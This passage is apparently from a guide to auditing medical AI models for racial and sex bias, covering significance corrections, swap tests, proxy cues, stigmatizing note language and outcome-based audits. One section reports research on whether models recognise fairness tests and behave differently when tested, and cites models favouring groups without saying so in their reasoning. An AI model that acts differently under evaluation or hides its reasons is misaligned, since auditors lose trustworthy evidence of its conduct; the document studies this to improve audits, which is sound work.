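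The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which they applied to the whole study, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It ranks all 1,386 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than 0.05 × *k*/1,386, where *k* is its rank. Every result with that p-value or a smaller one counts as a finding. If only one result counted as a finding, its p-value would have to be below 0.00004.

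Before correction, 25 comparisons had p-values below 0.05. None survived the study-wide correction. Six survived the Holm correction within their own sets, and in all six the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or offered an opioid more often than it did for the White man:

| Configuration | Black patient | Difference from White man |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Man | Pain rated 0.15 points higher |
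| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Man | Pain rated 0.15 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Man | Opioid offered 10.3 percentage points more often |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Woman | Opioid offered 10.0 percentage points more often |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | Woman | Pain rated 0.16 points higher |
| Beam 501B, reasoning on | Woman | Pain rated 0.17 points higher |

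Correcting for 1,386 comparisons is strict, and nearly half of them could not have reached significance after correction. Those comparisons used only six cases, which allow 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign signs to the case averages, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Leaving them out would still not make the six results significant. The strongest, for Beam, had an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0007, which would miss the threshold even if the correction covered only the 714 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases.

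The number of surviving differences is also about what chance could produce. The Q-Pain results form 102 sets of seven, and the Holm method limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in each set, so chance alone would produce false alarms in up to about five sets on average. The six differences come from five sets. Their shared direction is harder to attribute to chance. When the prompt stated race, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients', by a median of 0.03 points. The 15 results are not independent because the configurations answered the same cases and some share an underlying model. A slight tendency in favour of Black patients is plausible but unproven, and it would be too small to matter clinically on a ten-point scale.

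### What a null result can exclude

When an audit finds no significant difference between groups, there may be no difference, or the audit may have been too small to detect one. Equivalence testing separates these possibilities. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the actual difference. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the auditor can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. If any of the interval lies outside, the auditor can't draw that conclusion.

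Young and Matthews set the margin for pain ratings at one point, half the change that chronic pain researchers treat as clinically important. All 574 differences in pain ratings were within this margin. One point is generous for a test of bias, but 237 of the 238 differences on the Q-Pain cases were also within a quarter of a point. The study therefore provides good evidence that race and sex made very little difference to pain ratings.

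Llama 3.2 3B passed because it gave each of the six drafted cases one fixed pain rating, whatever the patient's identity and however often the researchers asked. A model this insensitive would show no bias in its ratings even if its other decisions were unfair.

The opioid results are compatible with much larger biases. In the first part of the study, which tested four open-weight models on the six drafted cases, the intervals for strong opioids extended as far as 25 percentage points below the White man's rate and 20 points above it. Disparities in clinicians' prescribing can be smaller than that. In the emergency department that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid. A model could have reproduced that 11-point gap without the six-case test ruling it out.

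The range was narrower on the 50 Q-Pain cases. Of 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid, all were within 16 points and 229 were within ten, but only 170 were within five. The cases were also a weak test of this decision, because the dataset's expert would offer an opioid in every one. Nine of the 17 configurations did so for the White man at least 95% of the time, which suggests that few of the cases were borderline.

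An auditor can estimate before starting how small an effect the audit could find. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that would give a significant result in 80% of audits:

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary between samples of cases. The multiplier of 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, the minimum detectable effect was about 30 percentage points for strong opioids on the six drafted cases, and about 5 points for opioid offers on the 50 Q-Pain cases.

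For a swap test with one run per version, the standard error is roughly the square root of the flip rate divided by the number of cases. With a flip rate of 12% and 400 cases, the standard error is √(0.12/400) = 0.017, so the audit could detect a difference of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 1,000 cases. These figures are for a single comparison, and correcting for multiple comparisons raises them.

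Repeated runs can reduce the standard error, and so can using the same seed (the number that fixes the random draws in sampling) for both versions. But a flip rate measured with a shared seed is not comparable with a noise floor measured with different seeds. When Young and Matthews re-ran identical Q-Pain prompts with different seeds, Ministral-3 14B changed its pain rating in 50.5% of pairs. When the patient's identity also changed, the rate was 50.4%. With the same seed for both identities, it was 10.1%. An auditor who compared 10.1% with 50.5% would wrongly conclude that the flip rate was far below the noise floor. Some services also ignore the seed or do not accept one.

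### Why this audit found little and others found bias

Young and Matthews report that the original Q-Pain tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 found significant differences in treatment between groups defined by race and gender. Both models predate the training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. The 2026 audit used cases from the same dataset and found no such disadvantage. Newer training is a likely explanation, but the prompts and statistics also changed. Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024) had already tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*. They found no effect of race or sex, but did not report how large an effect they could have missed.

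A demographic effect can also be too small for an audit to detect. In *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 1,000 pain vignettes in 34 versions each and collected 3.4 million responses. They report that the odds of an opioid recommendation were 1.73 times as high for Black homeless patients as for patients with no label. In the cases without cancer, the models recommended opioids for about 41% of Black homeless patients and 38% of unlabelled patients, which gives an odds ratio of only about 1.13. The reported ratio is probably higher because the statistical model compares versions of the same case, and in most cases the decision was not close enough for a label to change it. The 2026 audit could easily have missed a gap of 3 percentage points.

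EQUITRIAGE had similar statistical power. With 9,346 pairs, it could detect a net shift of about one percentage point, so it easily detected DeepSeek-V3.1's shift of 4.4 points against women. An audit with 50 cases could miss a shift of that size, but a very large audit can find differences too small to matter. Liu and colleagues found that, in one case, Chinese models' average agreement with a statement about pain treatment was 4.25 for men and 4.12 for women. The difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but that does not show that a gap of 0.13 would change anyone's treatment.

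The design of the task can also hide bias. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain score in each case, and two of their four models copied it every time. The researchers then removed the scores, because a copied number cannot show whether a model's judgment is biased. Omar and colleagues' vignettes included pain scores, which may explain why their models' pain ratings were almost identical across groups even though the opioid recommendations differed. Young and Matthews asked for a short answer with one sentence of explanation, which may also have hidden differences that a longer answer would show.

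The audits may disagree mainly because they tested different attributes. In Omar and colleagues' study, the odds ratio for an opioid recommendation, compared with unlabelled patients, was 1.64 for homeless patients of unstated race and 1.61 for White homeless patients, almost as high as for Black homeless patients. Housing therefore seems to account for most of that effect. Low-income patients had lower odds than unlabelled patients, at 0.78. Young and Matthews also cite an emergency triage audit that found harmful changes in priority after mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use, but none after mentions of race, language or insurance.

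Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, so their result doesn't rule out bias by housing, income or insurance. It also doesn't rule out bias in other configurations of the models they tested. The share of White men for whom a model recommended the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. For Gemma 3 12B, moving from a compressed local copy to a fuller-precision copy on an outside server raised the share of high-dose recommendations by about 25 percentage points. The researchers found no change in how the model treated different groups. But a shift that large changes which cases are close calls, so a hospital that makes a similar move should repeat the audit.

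## Names, proxies and realistic notes: when a swap test misleads

A swap test measures a model's response to particular words, so an audit can mislead even with enough cases, a measured noise floor and the right statistical corrections. A hospital wants to know how the model treats Black patients, which depends on everything in their notes. A model that ignores the words the auditor chose can pass even if it reacts to others. It can also fail because of something about the chosen words that is unrelated to race.

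### Different cues, different verdicts

For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In each prompt, a user asked for advice about health, salary or legal rights. In a typical health prompt, the user mentioned unexplained weight loss and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether to see a doctor. The researchers chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender. They signalled the user's race in four ways: an explicit label, a first name, a history of earlier chats, and African American Vernacular English.

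The researchers tested three models on three topics. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues produced opposite results for which race the model favoured, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The researchers then used the direction found with most cues as the reference for each combination. Results from a single cue differed from that reference in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. For race, results from dialect differed in six of the nine combinations and those from chat history in five, while those from names rarely did.

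These percentages pool health with salaries and law, so they are not an error rate for medical audits. The majority is not necessarily right, and many of the differences were small. But the choice of cue clearly mattered more than the choice of group. Across prompts, the changes in answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users with the same cue, compared with about 0.66 between users of the same race with different cues.

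Models often fail to connect names with race, so a name test may find no effect for that reason alone. When users were explicitly labeled Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 guessed that they were Black more than 99% of the time. When users had typically Black first names, Llama guessed this for 5% to 11% of them and GPT-5.2 for 9% to 36%, depending on the list of names.

Cues also carry other information. The dialect prompts, for example, had a lower reading level than the standard ones. OLMo never predicted from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. OLMo was probably responding to the form of the language.

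The remedy is to use several cues and report the result for each, along with the range. The cues should be ones that will appear in the model's actual input. If the hospital's software strips names from notes before sending them, a name test is weak evidence of how the model will treat that hospital's patients. The auditor can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, what race it infers from each cue. If it rarely infers the intended race, a null result may be weak evidence that race has no effect, although OLMo's behaviour shows that a cue can have an effect without any such inference.

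Mossé and colleagues count a model as relying on race only if different cues for race have similar effects, and Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that many models will not meet this criterion.

### One unusual name

In the six-case part of Young and Matthews's pain audit, which used names to signal identity, Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain 0.03 to 0.12 points higher than White men's on a ten-point scale, but most of that gap came from one name. The audit used two names for each group. On average, the other seven groups' ratings were 0.133 points higher than those for patients called Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than those for patients called Todd Walsh. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker for White men would have concluded that the model took their pain less seriously than everyone else's.

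An odd reference name is worse than an odd name elsewhere because it affects every comparison. Here, all seven differences in the same direction may come from one name, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem. Young and Matthews rightly call this a hypothesis. Greg Baker's average was 7.67 and Todd Walsh's was 7.77, each from 30 responses, so their totals differ by three rating points.

More runs of the same name don't solve this problem, but more names do. Suppose that a model's ratings vary between names of the same group with a standard deviation *s*, and that the auditor uses *k* names per group. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error of the difference between two groups is still

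standard error = *s* × √(2/*k*)

If *s* is 0.1 points, this gives 0.14 for one name per group, 0.10 for two and 0.045 for ten. Young and Matthews used ten names per group on the 50 Q-Pain cases. An auditor should also recalculate the result leaving out one name at a time, to see whether it depends on a single name.

Names suggest age, social class and region as well as race. If a model reacts to "Tamika" but not to other names common among Black women, the cause may be class or age. A longer list of names does not solve this if all the Black names on it suggest a lower income than the White ones.

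### When a model recognises the test

A model might answer more carefully if it recognises a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, examined this in five recent models, using cases about job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients. In one format, the models ranked four candidates side by side. When the candidates differed only in names that suggested different races, the models always ranked them equally. In a separate conversation, the researchers then showed each model the request it had been given and asked what the request was for. The models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when answering in their own words, and 100% of the time when choosing from a list of possible purposes.

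When the four candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models still ranked them equally every time and called the request a fairness test 89% of the time. Four nearly identical applications look like a test whatever the difference between them, so these responses don't show that the models were hiding a preference. This format can't reveal a preference, because a tie is a sensible answer to such similar applications when the instructions allow ties.

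The list of purposes led the models to report fairness tests even where there were none. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some tests by giving the four candidates different qualifications, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list. Given the list of purposes, the models classified 70% of these disguised sets as fairness tests, but they also classified 74% of placebo sets that way, though all four candidates in a placebo set had names from the same race and sex. When the models answered in their own words, the rate for disguised sets was only 2%. A recognition rate therefore means little without a placebo for comparison.

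Most swap tests on medical notes send one version per conversation, so the model never sees the other version and the 89% figure does not apply. An explicit label may still stand out, because real notes seldom open with words like "a 38-year-old Black woman". Young and Matthews's models tended to rate Black patients' pain slightly higher. This tendency was weaker when names signalled race, appearing in 12 of the 17 configurations instead of 15. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training has taught models to be careful when a prompt states a patient's race. Auditors therefore have reason to embed cues in ordinary notes. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) cites realistic hiring tests in which models favoured women and Black candidates without mentioning it in their reasoning.

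The format of the question can matter as much as the patient's identity. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences in their 36 planned comparisons between groups after correction, but candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 of a place on average. That is about twice the largest demographic effect on the rankings, although the data can't establish that list order matters more. A hospital whose software ranks waiting patients should rotate their order in its audit, because a model that favours the first patient listed could otherwise appear to favour a race.

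One of the researchers' own checks almost produced a false alarm. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring cases, a racial gap of 0.32 appeared. The Black and White names in that subset had been attached to different applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared candidates with the same application. An audit that tests only a subset of cases therefore needs to use the same cases for every group.

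Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings to test whether their analysis could detect them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the confidence interval for the smaller one included zero. An auditor can do this with any set of results to see how large a bias the analysis would miss.

### What stays in the note after the swap

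Replacing "Black" with "White" changes one word and leaves every proxy for race in place. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, measured how much information about race those proxies contain. They collected nurses' notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at one hospital in Boston and one in New York, and deleted words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". From the New York notes they also removed neighbourhoods, area codes and hospital names that could reveal race. They then trained classifiers to predict each patient's race from the remaining text.

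The best classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen White patient, so guessing would give 0.5. Removing the 25 words most predictive of each race from the Boston notes lowered the AUC only to 0.73, so an auditor can't hide patients' race just by removing a longer list of words.

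Some of the words that predicted a patient's race were medical, such as "sickle" and "asthma" for Black patients. Others concerned religion or background, such as "Baptist" for Black patients and "kosher" and "Russian" for White patients. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was White, possibly because nurses overlook these signs on darker skin. Some words were judgments of the patient. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. In Boston, "difficult" appeared in the notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients, but some of those notes described a "difficult stick", a patient whose veins are hard to find.

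Adam and colleagues pooled all the notes from a patient's stay, which averaged about 24 per patient in Boston and 119 in New York. A single triage note must reveal much less. When they asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten Boston notes, the physicians were right 54% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models detect signs of race that experts cannot. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because they had picked four notes that their model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model would also have scored about 50%.

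A simulation shows how a model can pass on bias through proxies. Researchers took equal numbers of Black and White patients from Boston and randomly labeled half of each group as having a condition that called for treatment. They then invented records in which doctors treated eligible White patients more often than eligible Black patients, and trained a simple model on these records and the patients' notes, with race words removed. When the treatment rates in the records differed by 10 percentage points, the model recommended treatment about 3 points less often for Black patients. When they differed by 30 points, the model's recommendation rates differed by nearly 10.

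A swap test would have found nothing wrong with this model. Its training data never used "Black" or "White" to describe a patient, so it had no weight for either word, and inserting them would have produced a flip rate of zero. A language model's training data does include these words, but the model can learn the same associations with the rest of the note.

### Changing the proxies themselves

An auditor can test a proxy like any other cue, by writing two versions of the note that differ only in the proxy. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang did this for 32 proxies, from insurance to missed appointments. GPT-4o mini rated the urgency of 220 real emergency visits in three versions: with a favourable sentence added, with an unfavourable sentence added and with neither. Average urgency ratings differed significantly between the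 favourable and unfavourable versions for about 24 of the 32 proxies, whereas chance alone would produce one or two such differences.

It is less clear whether these differences are faults, because many proxies have medical meaning. GPT-4o mini rated patients as more urgent if they had come by ambulance, which is often reasonable because people call ambulances when they are very ill. But in the same hospital's records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same urgency level. A model that treats arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity will therefore tend to rate White patients as more urgent than equally ill Black patients.

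The wording can make the ambiguity worse. Zhang removed clinical information from the sentences, which ChatGPT had drafted, but some remained:

| Proxy | Wording in the test | Medical information it adds | A cleaner pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | "uninsured and reports delaying care due to cost concerns" | The illness may be more advanced | "Insurance: none" and "Insurance: commercial" |
| Work | "irregular night shifts in manual labor and reports frequent fatigue" | Fatigue is a symptom | "Works nights in a warehouse" and "Works days in an office" |
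| Distance | "arrived within 10 minutes of symptom onset" | The illness began very recently | "Lives 2 miles away" and "Lives 50 miles away" |
| Mental health | "history of depression and anxiety and currently feels stressed" | Stress is a current complaint | "Past depression" and "No past depression" |

Even the cleaner pairs do not remove all medical meaning. A patient who lives 50 miles away, for example, may have waited longer for care. The auditor can state the relevant medical fact in both versions, such as "Symptoms began 40 minutes ago". If the model still rates the distant patient differently, a longer delay can't be the reason.

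Another approach is to vary the proxy and race together. In the triage formula used earlier, having no regular doctor lowers the logit difference by 0.5 for patients of either race. Suppose that an audit of another model gave these results:

| | Regular doctor | No regular doctor | Effect of having no doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.9 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| Black | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.8 |

There may be a medical reason for the 0.5, but it would apply to both races, so it can't justify the additional 0.3 for Black patients. This comparison also tests Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's suggestion that people interpret the same fact differently depending on a patient's race.

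The most direct approach is to compare the model's ratings with what patients turned out to need. The triage audit mentioned earlier, which Young and Matthews cite, did this and also found harmful changes in priority when notes mentioned frequent visits or age. Both details can be medically relevant and can attract prejudice, so comparing two versions of a note could not have shown whether the changes were harmful.

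### Judgmental language

Some phrases reflect the writer's attitude more than facts about the patient. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 passages with doubting, blaming or insulting versions. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. All nine models they tested tended to recommend less intensive care after reading the judgmental notes, and even a single judgmental sentence shifted decisions significantly. Doubt about the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on treatment.

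Huang and colleagues also varied the patients' names, ages, sexes and, except in the sickle cell notes, races. These changes had far smaller effects than the judgmental language, so all nine models could have passed a standard swap test. If staff write judgmental phrases more often about Black patients, as the New York figures for "demanding" suggest, the models would recommend less care for those patients even if race itself had no effect on the recommendations.

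Some of the paired passages differ in the facts they contain. One neutral note describes a patient who "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" and usually needs opioids for them. The judgmental version calls the patient "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently", which leaves out the number of crises and the reason for the visits. The missing facts could account for some of the effect. An auditor can avoid this by changing only the verb, for example from "reports" to "claims".

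A hospital can search its own records for stigmatizing phrases to test. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* describes a model trained to find such language. It classified intensive-care notes with 97.2% accuracy and notes from another health system with 97.9%. The search matters because staff copy text from old notes into new ones, as *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out. One clinician's remark can therefore reach the audited model at many later visits.

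An auditor can use the calculation for "no regular doctor" to find how much another phrase adds to the average racial gap. Suppose that "demanding" lowered the chance of a strong painkiller by 20 percentage points. With the New York shares of 1.2% and 0.5%, it would add only 0.14 points to the average gap, although the few patients it describes would be much worse off. A model can respond to hundreds of such phrases at once, so testing them one by one will not show their combined effect on each group.

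### Dialect and patients' own words

Nurses rarely write triage notes in a patient's dialect, but a chatbot that advises patients reads their own words. Dialect is hard to test because changing it also changes other features of the text. Tonneau and colleagues had a language model translate standard prompts into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the results. They compared these prompts with the standard versions, which do not mark a user as White in the way a label or name would. Adding a version in another informal style, at a similar reading level, would help separate the effect of this dialect from the effect of informal English.

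Translated prompts may also differ from what people really write. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) describes a test of medical search systems with two sets of questions. The first pairs questions in standard English with their translations into African American Language (another name for the dialect), so the facts match. The second contains questions that people wrote themselves, some in the dialect and some in standard English, so the language is real but the illnesses differ. A gap that appears in both sets is unlikely to come only from artificial language or only from differences in illness.

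Longer retellings introduce more differences. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who speaks in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphors. On average, twelve open models answered 63.5% of questions correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the financial voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. In one dementia case, eight of eleven models chose the correct disease when the clinical wording was "no hallucinations". When the patient instead said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", eight of eleven incorrectly chose Lewy body dementia, which is known for visual hallucinations.

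The retellings were matched less closely than the two versions in a swap test. The patients' accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, about half did not give the age as a number, and most added a detail that could matter medically, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues checked whether these differences explained the result. In the 106 cases where both patient accounts gave the age and added at most one relevant detail, the gap was still 6.5 percentage points. In 84 cases, the financial account happened to include the whole original case word for word, and the models still did 6.8 points worse on it than on the clinical version.

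These checks make it unlikely that missing facts explain the whole gap. They don't show that the voice alone caused it, because the researchers also used a more random setting to generate the patients' accounts. They also don't show bias against any real community, because Singh and colleagues describe the voices as controlled templates, and the physicians who reviewed them found the cultural voice the least realistic.

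### Implausible patients and distracting text

A swap can also produce a kind of patient who rarely appears in the model's training data. For example, an auditor might change "White" to "Black" in a note about a Russian-speaking patient who eats kosher food. Such patients exist, and a model should treat them fairly, but a change in its answer may be due to the unusual combination rather than to race.

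The auditor can separate the two effects by swapping labels in both directions. Let *r* be the average effect of "Black" compared with "White", and *o* the effect of a label that does not fit the rest of the note. In White patients' notes, "Black" is the label that does not fit, so the measured difference ("Black" minus "White") is *r* + *o*. In Black patients' notes, "White" does not fit, so the difference is *r* − *o*. If the differences in the logit are −0.6 and −0.2, then *r* is their average, −0.4, and *o* is half the gap between them, −0.2. An auditor who used only White patients' notes would overestimate the effect of race by half. The calculation assumes that *r* and *o* are the same in both sets of notes.

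Some combinations of patient and clinical details are too implausible to include in the main results. Huang and colleagues therefore used only Black patients in their sickle cell notes. Young and Matthews used patients of all four races in their sickle cell case, but reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis without it. Aljohani and colleagues tested a line about an "active substance-use disorder with prior treatment episodes" on notes from a children's emergency department, though it would make no sense for a two-year-old. One of Zhang's sentences describes the patient as "recognizing his symptoms promptly", even when the patient is a woman. Clinicians should mark implausible versions before the test, and the auditor should report results with and without them.

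A model may also react to almost any added sentence. In Zhang's test, some proxies shifted the urgency level in the same direction whether the sentence was favourable or unfavourable. This is another reason to compare the two versions with each other rather than with the original note.

Sham lines can measure this sensitivity, and Aljohani and colleagues' method of comparing errors is another check that needs no extra runs. For each pair of added lines, they recorded whether both had moved the same child to the same wrong level. If "commercially insured" and "arrived by private vehicle" usually move the same children, those cases were probably borderline ones that many reassuring lines could change. If the insured and uninsured versions also get the same levels, the auditor should report sensitivity to irrelevant text, which can still harm patients, rather than insurance bias.

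## Comparing outcomes and errors across real patients

An outcome-disparity test compares what the model recommended with what each patient turned out to need. It can directly show whether a hospital's model misses more heart attacks among Black patients than among White ones, which the hospital might not learn even if it tested every cue it could think of.

Tests that compare outcomes and errors across real patients are still rare. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage and found that all the results on equity were projected from assumptions, not drawn from observed outcomes.

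### Building the comparison

The auditor first defines the cohort, for example every adult who came to the emergency department with chest pain last year. The model should not have influenced these patients' care. If staff acted on its advice, a patient may have recovered because of an immediate bed and would then look like a false alarm. The auditor can avoid this by running the model on past records, or on new patients with its answers hidden from staff. The model should receive only text that existed when the decision was made, since a note finished later may contain the diagnosis.

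Each patient then needs a group label. Patients' own answers about race are better than a clerk's guess. The auditor should use patients' insurance status on arrival, because American hospitals often help uninsured patients enrol in Medicaid during a stay. Using their status at discharge would put some of the sickest uninsured patients in the Medicaid group.

Which outcome and main measure to use depends on the harm each type of error causes. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models by subgroup, starts from who reads a score and what they do with it. For a model that predicts readmission, it prioritizes the rate of missed cases, because a high-risk patient whom the model misses goes home without extra support. An auditor might apply the same reasoning to chest pain by counting patients as needing an immediate bed if, within a day, they had a confirmed heart attack, needed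 an emergency procedure or died.

In this invented example, the model has assessed 1,000 White patients, 300 of whom needed an immediate bed, and 400 Black patients, 100 of whom needed one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bed recommended | 345 of 1,000: 34.5% (31.6 to 37.5) | 106 of 400: 26.5% (22.4 to 31.0) |
| Missed cases, among patients who needed a bed | 60 of 300: 20.0% (15.9 to 24.9) | 30 of 100: 30.0% (21.9 to 39.6) |
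| False alarms, among patients who did not | 105 of 700: 15.0% (12.5 to 17.8) | 36 of 300: 12.0% (8.8 to 16.2) |
| Recommended beds that patients needed | 240 of 345: 69.6% (64.5 to 74.2) | 70 of 106: 66.0% (56.6 to 74.4) |

The model missed 30% of Black patients who needed a bed and 20% of White patients. To see how much of that gap could be chance, the auditor calculates an interval for the difference itself. With missed-case rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ among *n*₁ and *n*₂ patients in need, it is approximately

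(*m*₂ − *m*₁) ± 1.96 × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)/*n*₁ + *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)/*n*₂)

This gives a range of −0.1 to 20.1 percentage points, so the data are barely compatible with no gap and equally compatible with a gap of 20 points. The audit covers 1,400 patients, but its main result depends on only 90 missed cases.

The formula assumes that each patient appears once. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) evaluates a model on 132,751 rows of data from 3,329 women, or about 40 rows each. Rows from one woman resemble each other, so treating them as independent would make the intervals far too narrow. The study instead used a bootstrap, recalculating the result on many random resamples of whole patients.

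Calibration takes more work to check with a language model, which often returns a triage level and no probability. The auditor can convert the logit difference into a probability, or count how many patients at each level turned out to need a bed. A common summary of calibration is the number of events observed divided by the number predicted. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, which concerns a conventional risk model, reports a ratio of 1.00 for Black, White, female and male patients alike. This ratio can hide errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel, and the average size of the error was somewhat larger for Black patients (0.015) than for the other groups (0.008 to 0.012).

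A model can also perform equally poorly for different groups. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) tested another conventional model on 62,285 records. The model missed 38.6% of readmissions among White patients and 38.7% among Black patients, and passed because no gap between groups exceeded 10 percentage points. A hospital should know both how many readmissions the model missed and that the 10-point limit would have allowed a much larger gap.

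### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known outcome test in medicine appeared in *Science* in 2019. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined a commercial algorithm, not a language model, that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which is extra help for people with complex illnesses. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers had data on 49,618 primary care patients at one academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White. Industry estimates suggest that similar tools assess about 200 million Americans a year.

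The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that it automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme, and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for their doctor to consider. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those identified automatically. This share rose to 46.5% when the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing relatively healthy White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

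The algorithm did not use race as an input. The problem was that its developers had trained it to predict each patient's future health care costs, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for need because sicker patients generally cost more. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients are less likely to receive treatment. A Black patient who costs $5,000 a year is therefore sicker, on average, than a White patient who costs the same.

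An auditor who had checked the scores against costs would have passed the algorithm, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. This is label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the patient's true need. If *L* is the recorded outcome, *Y* the true need, *S* the score and *A* the group, the algorithm satisfied

E(L | S = s, A = a) = E(L | S = s, A = b)

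where E means the average. This does not imply the same equation with *Y* in place of *L*, which is the one that matters to patients.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to change the label, so that a new version predicted a combination of cost and active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

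Detecting label bias requires a second outcome that is less affected by the same distortion. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returns to these data and compares total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as candidate labels. It uses a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, so a hospital may be able to screen its labels before it builds a large audit. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study the choice of inputs. When the label is biased, more information does not always help. Living far from a doctor predicts low spending, so adding distance to a model can improve its cost predictions but worsen its predictions of illness.

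In triage, the most convenient label is the level the nurse assigned. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* reports that a Californian study of five million visits found Black men 41% more likely than White women to be undertriaged. If 100 Black patients need an immediate bed and nurses recognise only 80 of them, a model that copies the nurses perfectly will miss the other 20, but an audit that uses the nurses' labels will count no misses.

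Later outcomes are also distorted. Hospital admission depends on a doctor's decision, and readmission depends on the patient coming back. If an uninsured man with worsening heart failure stays home because he fears the bill, he counts as a success in the readmission data. Death is much harder to mislabel, but it is rare, and good care prevents many deaths that would have shown that a case was urgent. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with at least two outcomes that depend on different people's decisions.

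### Gaps due to case mix and cut-offs

Groups can have different error rates even with a perfect label, because their patients have different illnesses. Suppose a model misses 10% of urgent chest-pain cases and 40% of urgent abdominal cases, whatever the patient's race. If three-quarters of the urgent White patients have chest pain and the rest have abdominal pain, the model misses 17.5% of them. If urgent Black patients are split evenly between the two complaints, it misses 25%. The 7.5-point gap disappears when the auditor compares patients with the same complaint.

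The prognosis study that resampled whole patients shows a similar pattern by age. From one age band to another, the share of positive cases rose from 27% to 60%, while the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.87. Across nearly all the study's subgroups, the correlation between the share of positive cases and the AUC was −0.78. Outcomes are harder to predict in some groups than in others, so comparing the groups' AUCs does not show whether the model handles similar patients differently.

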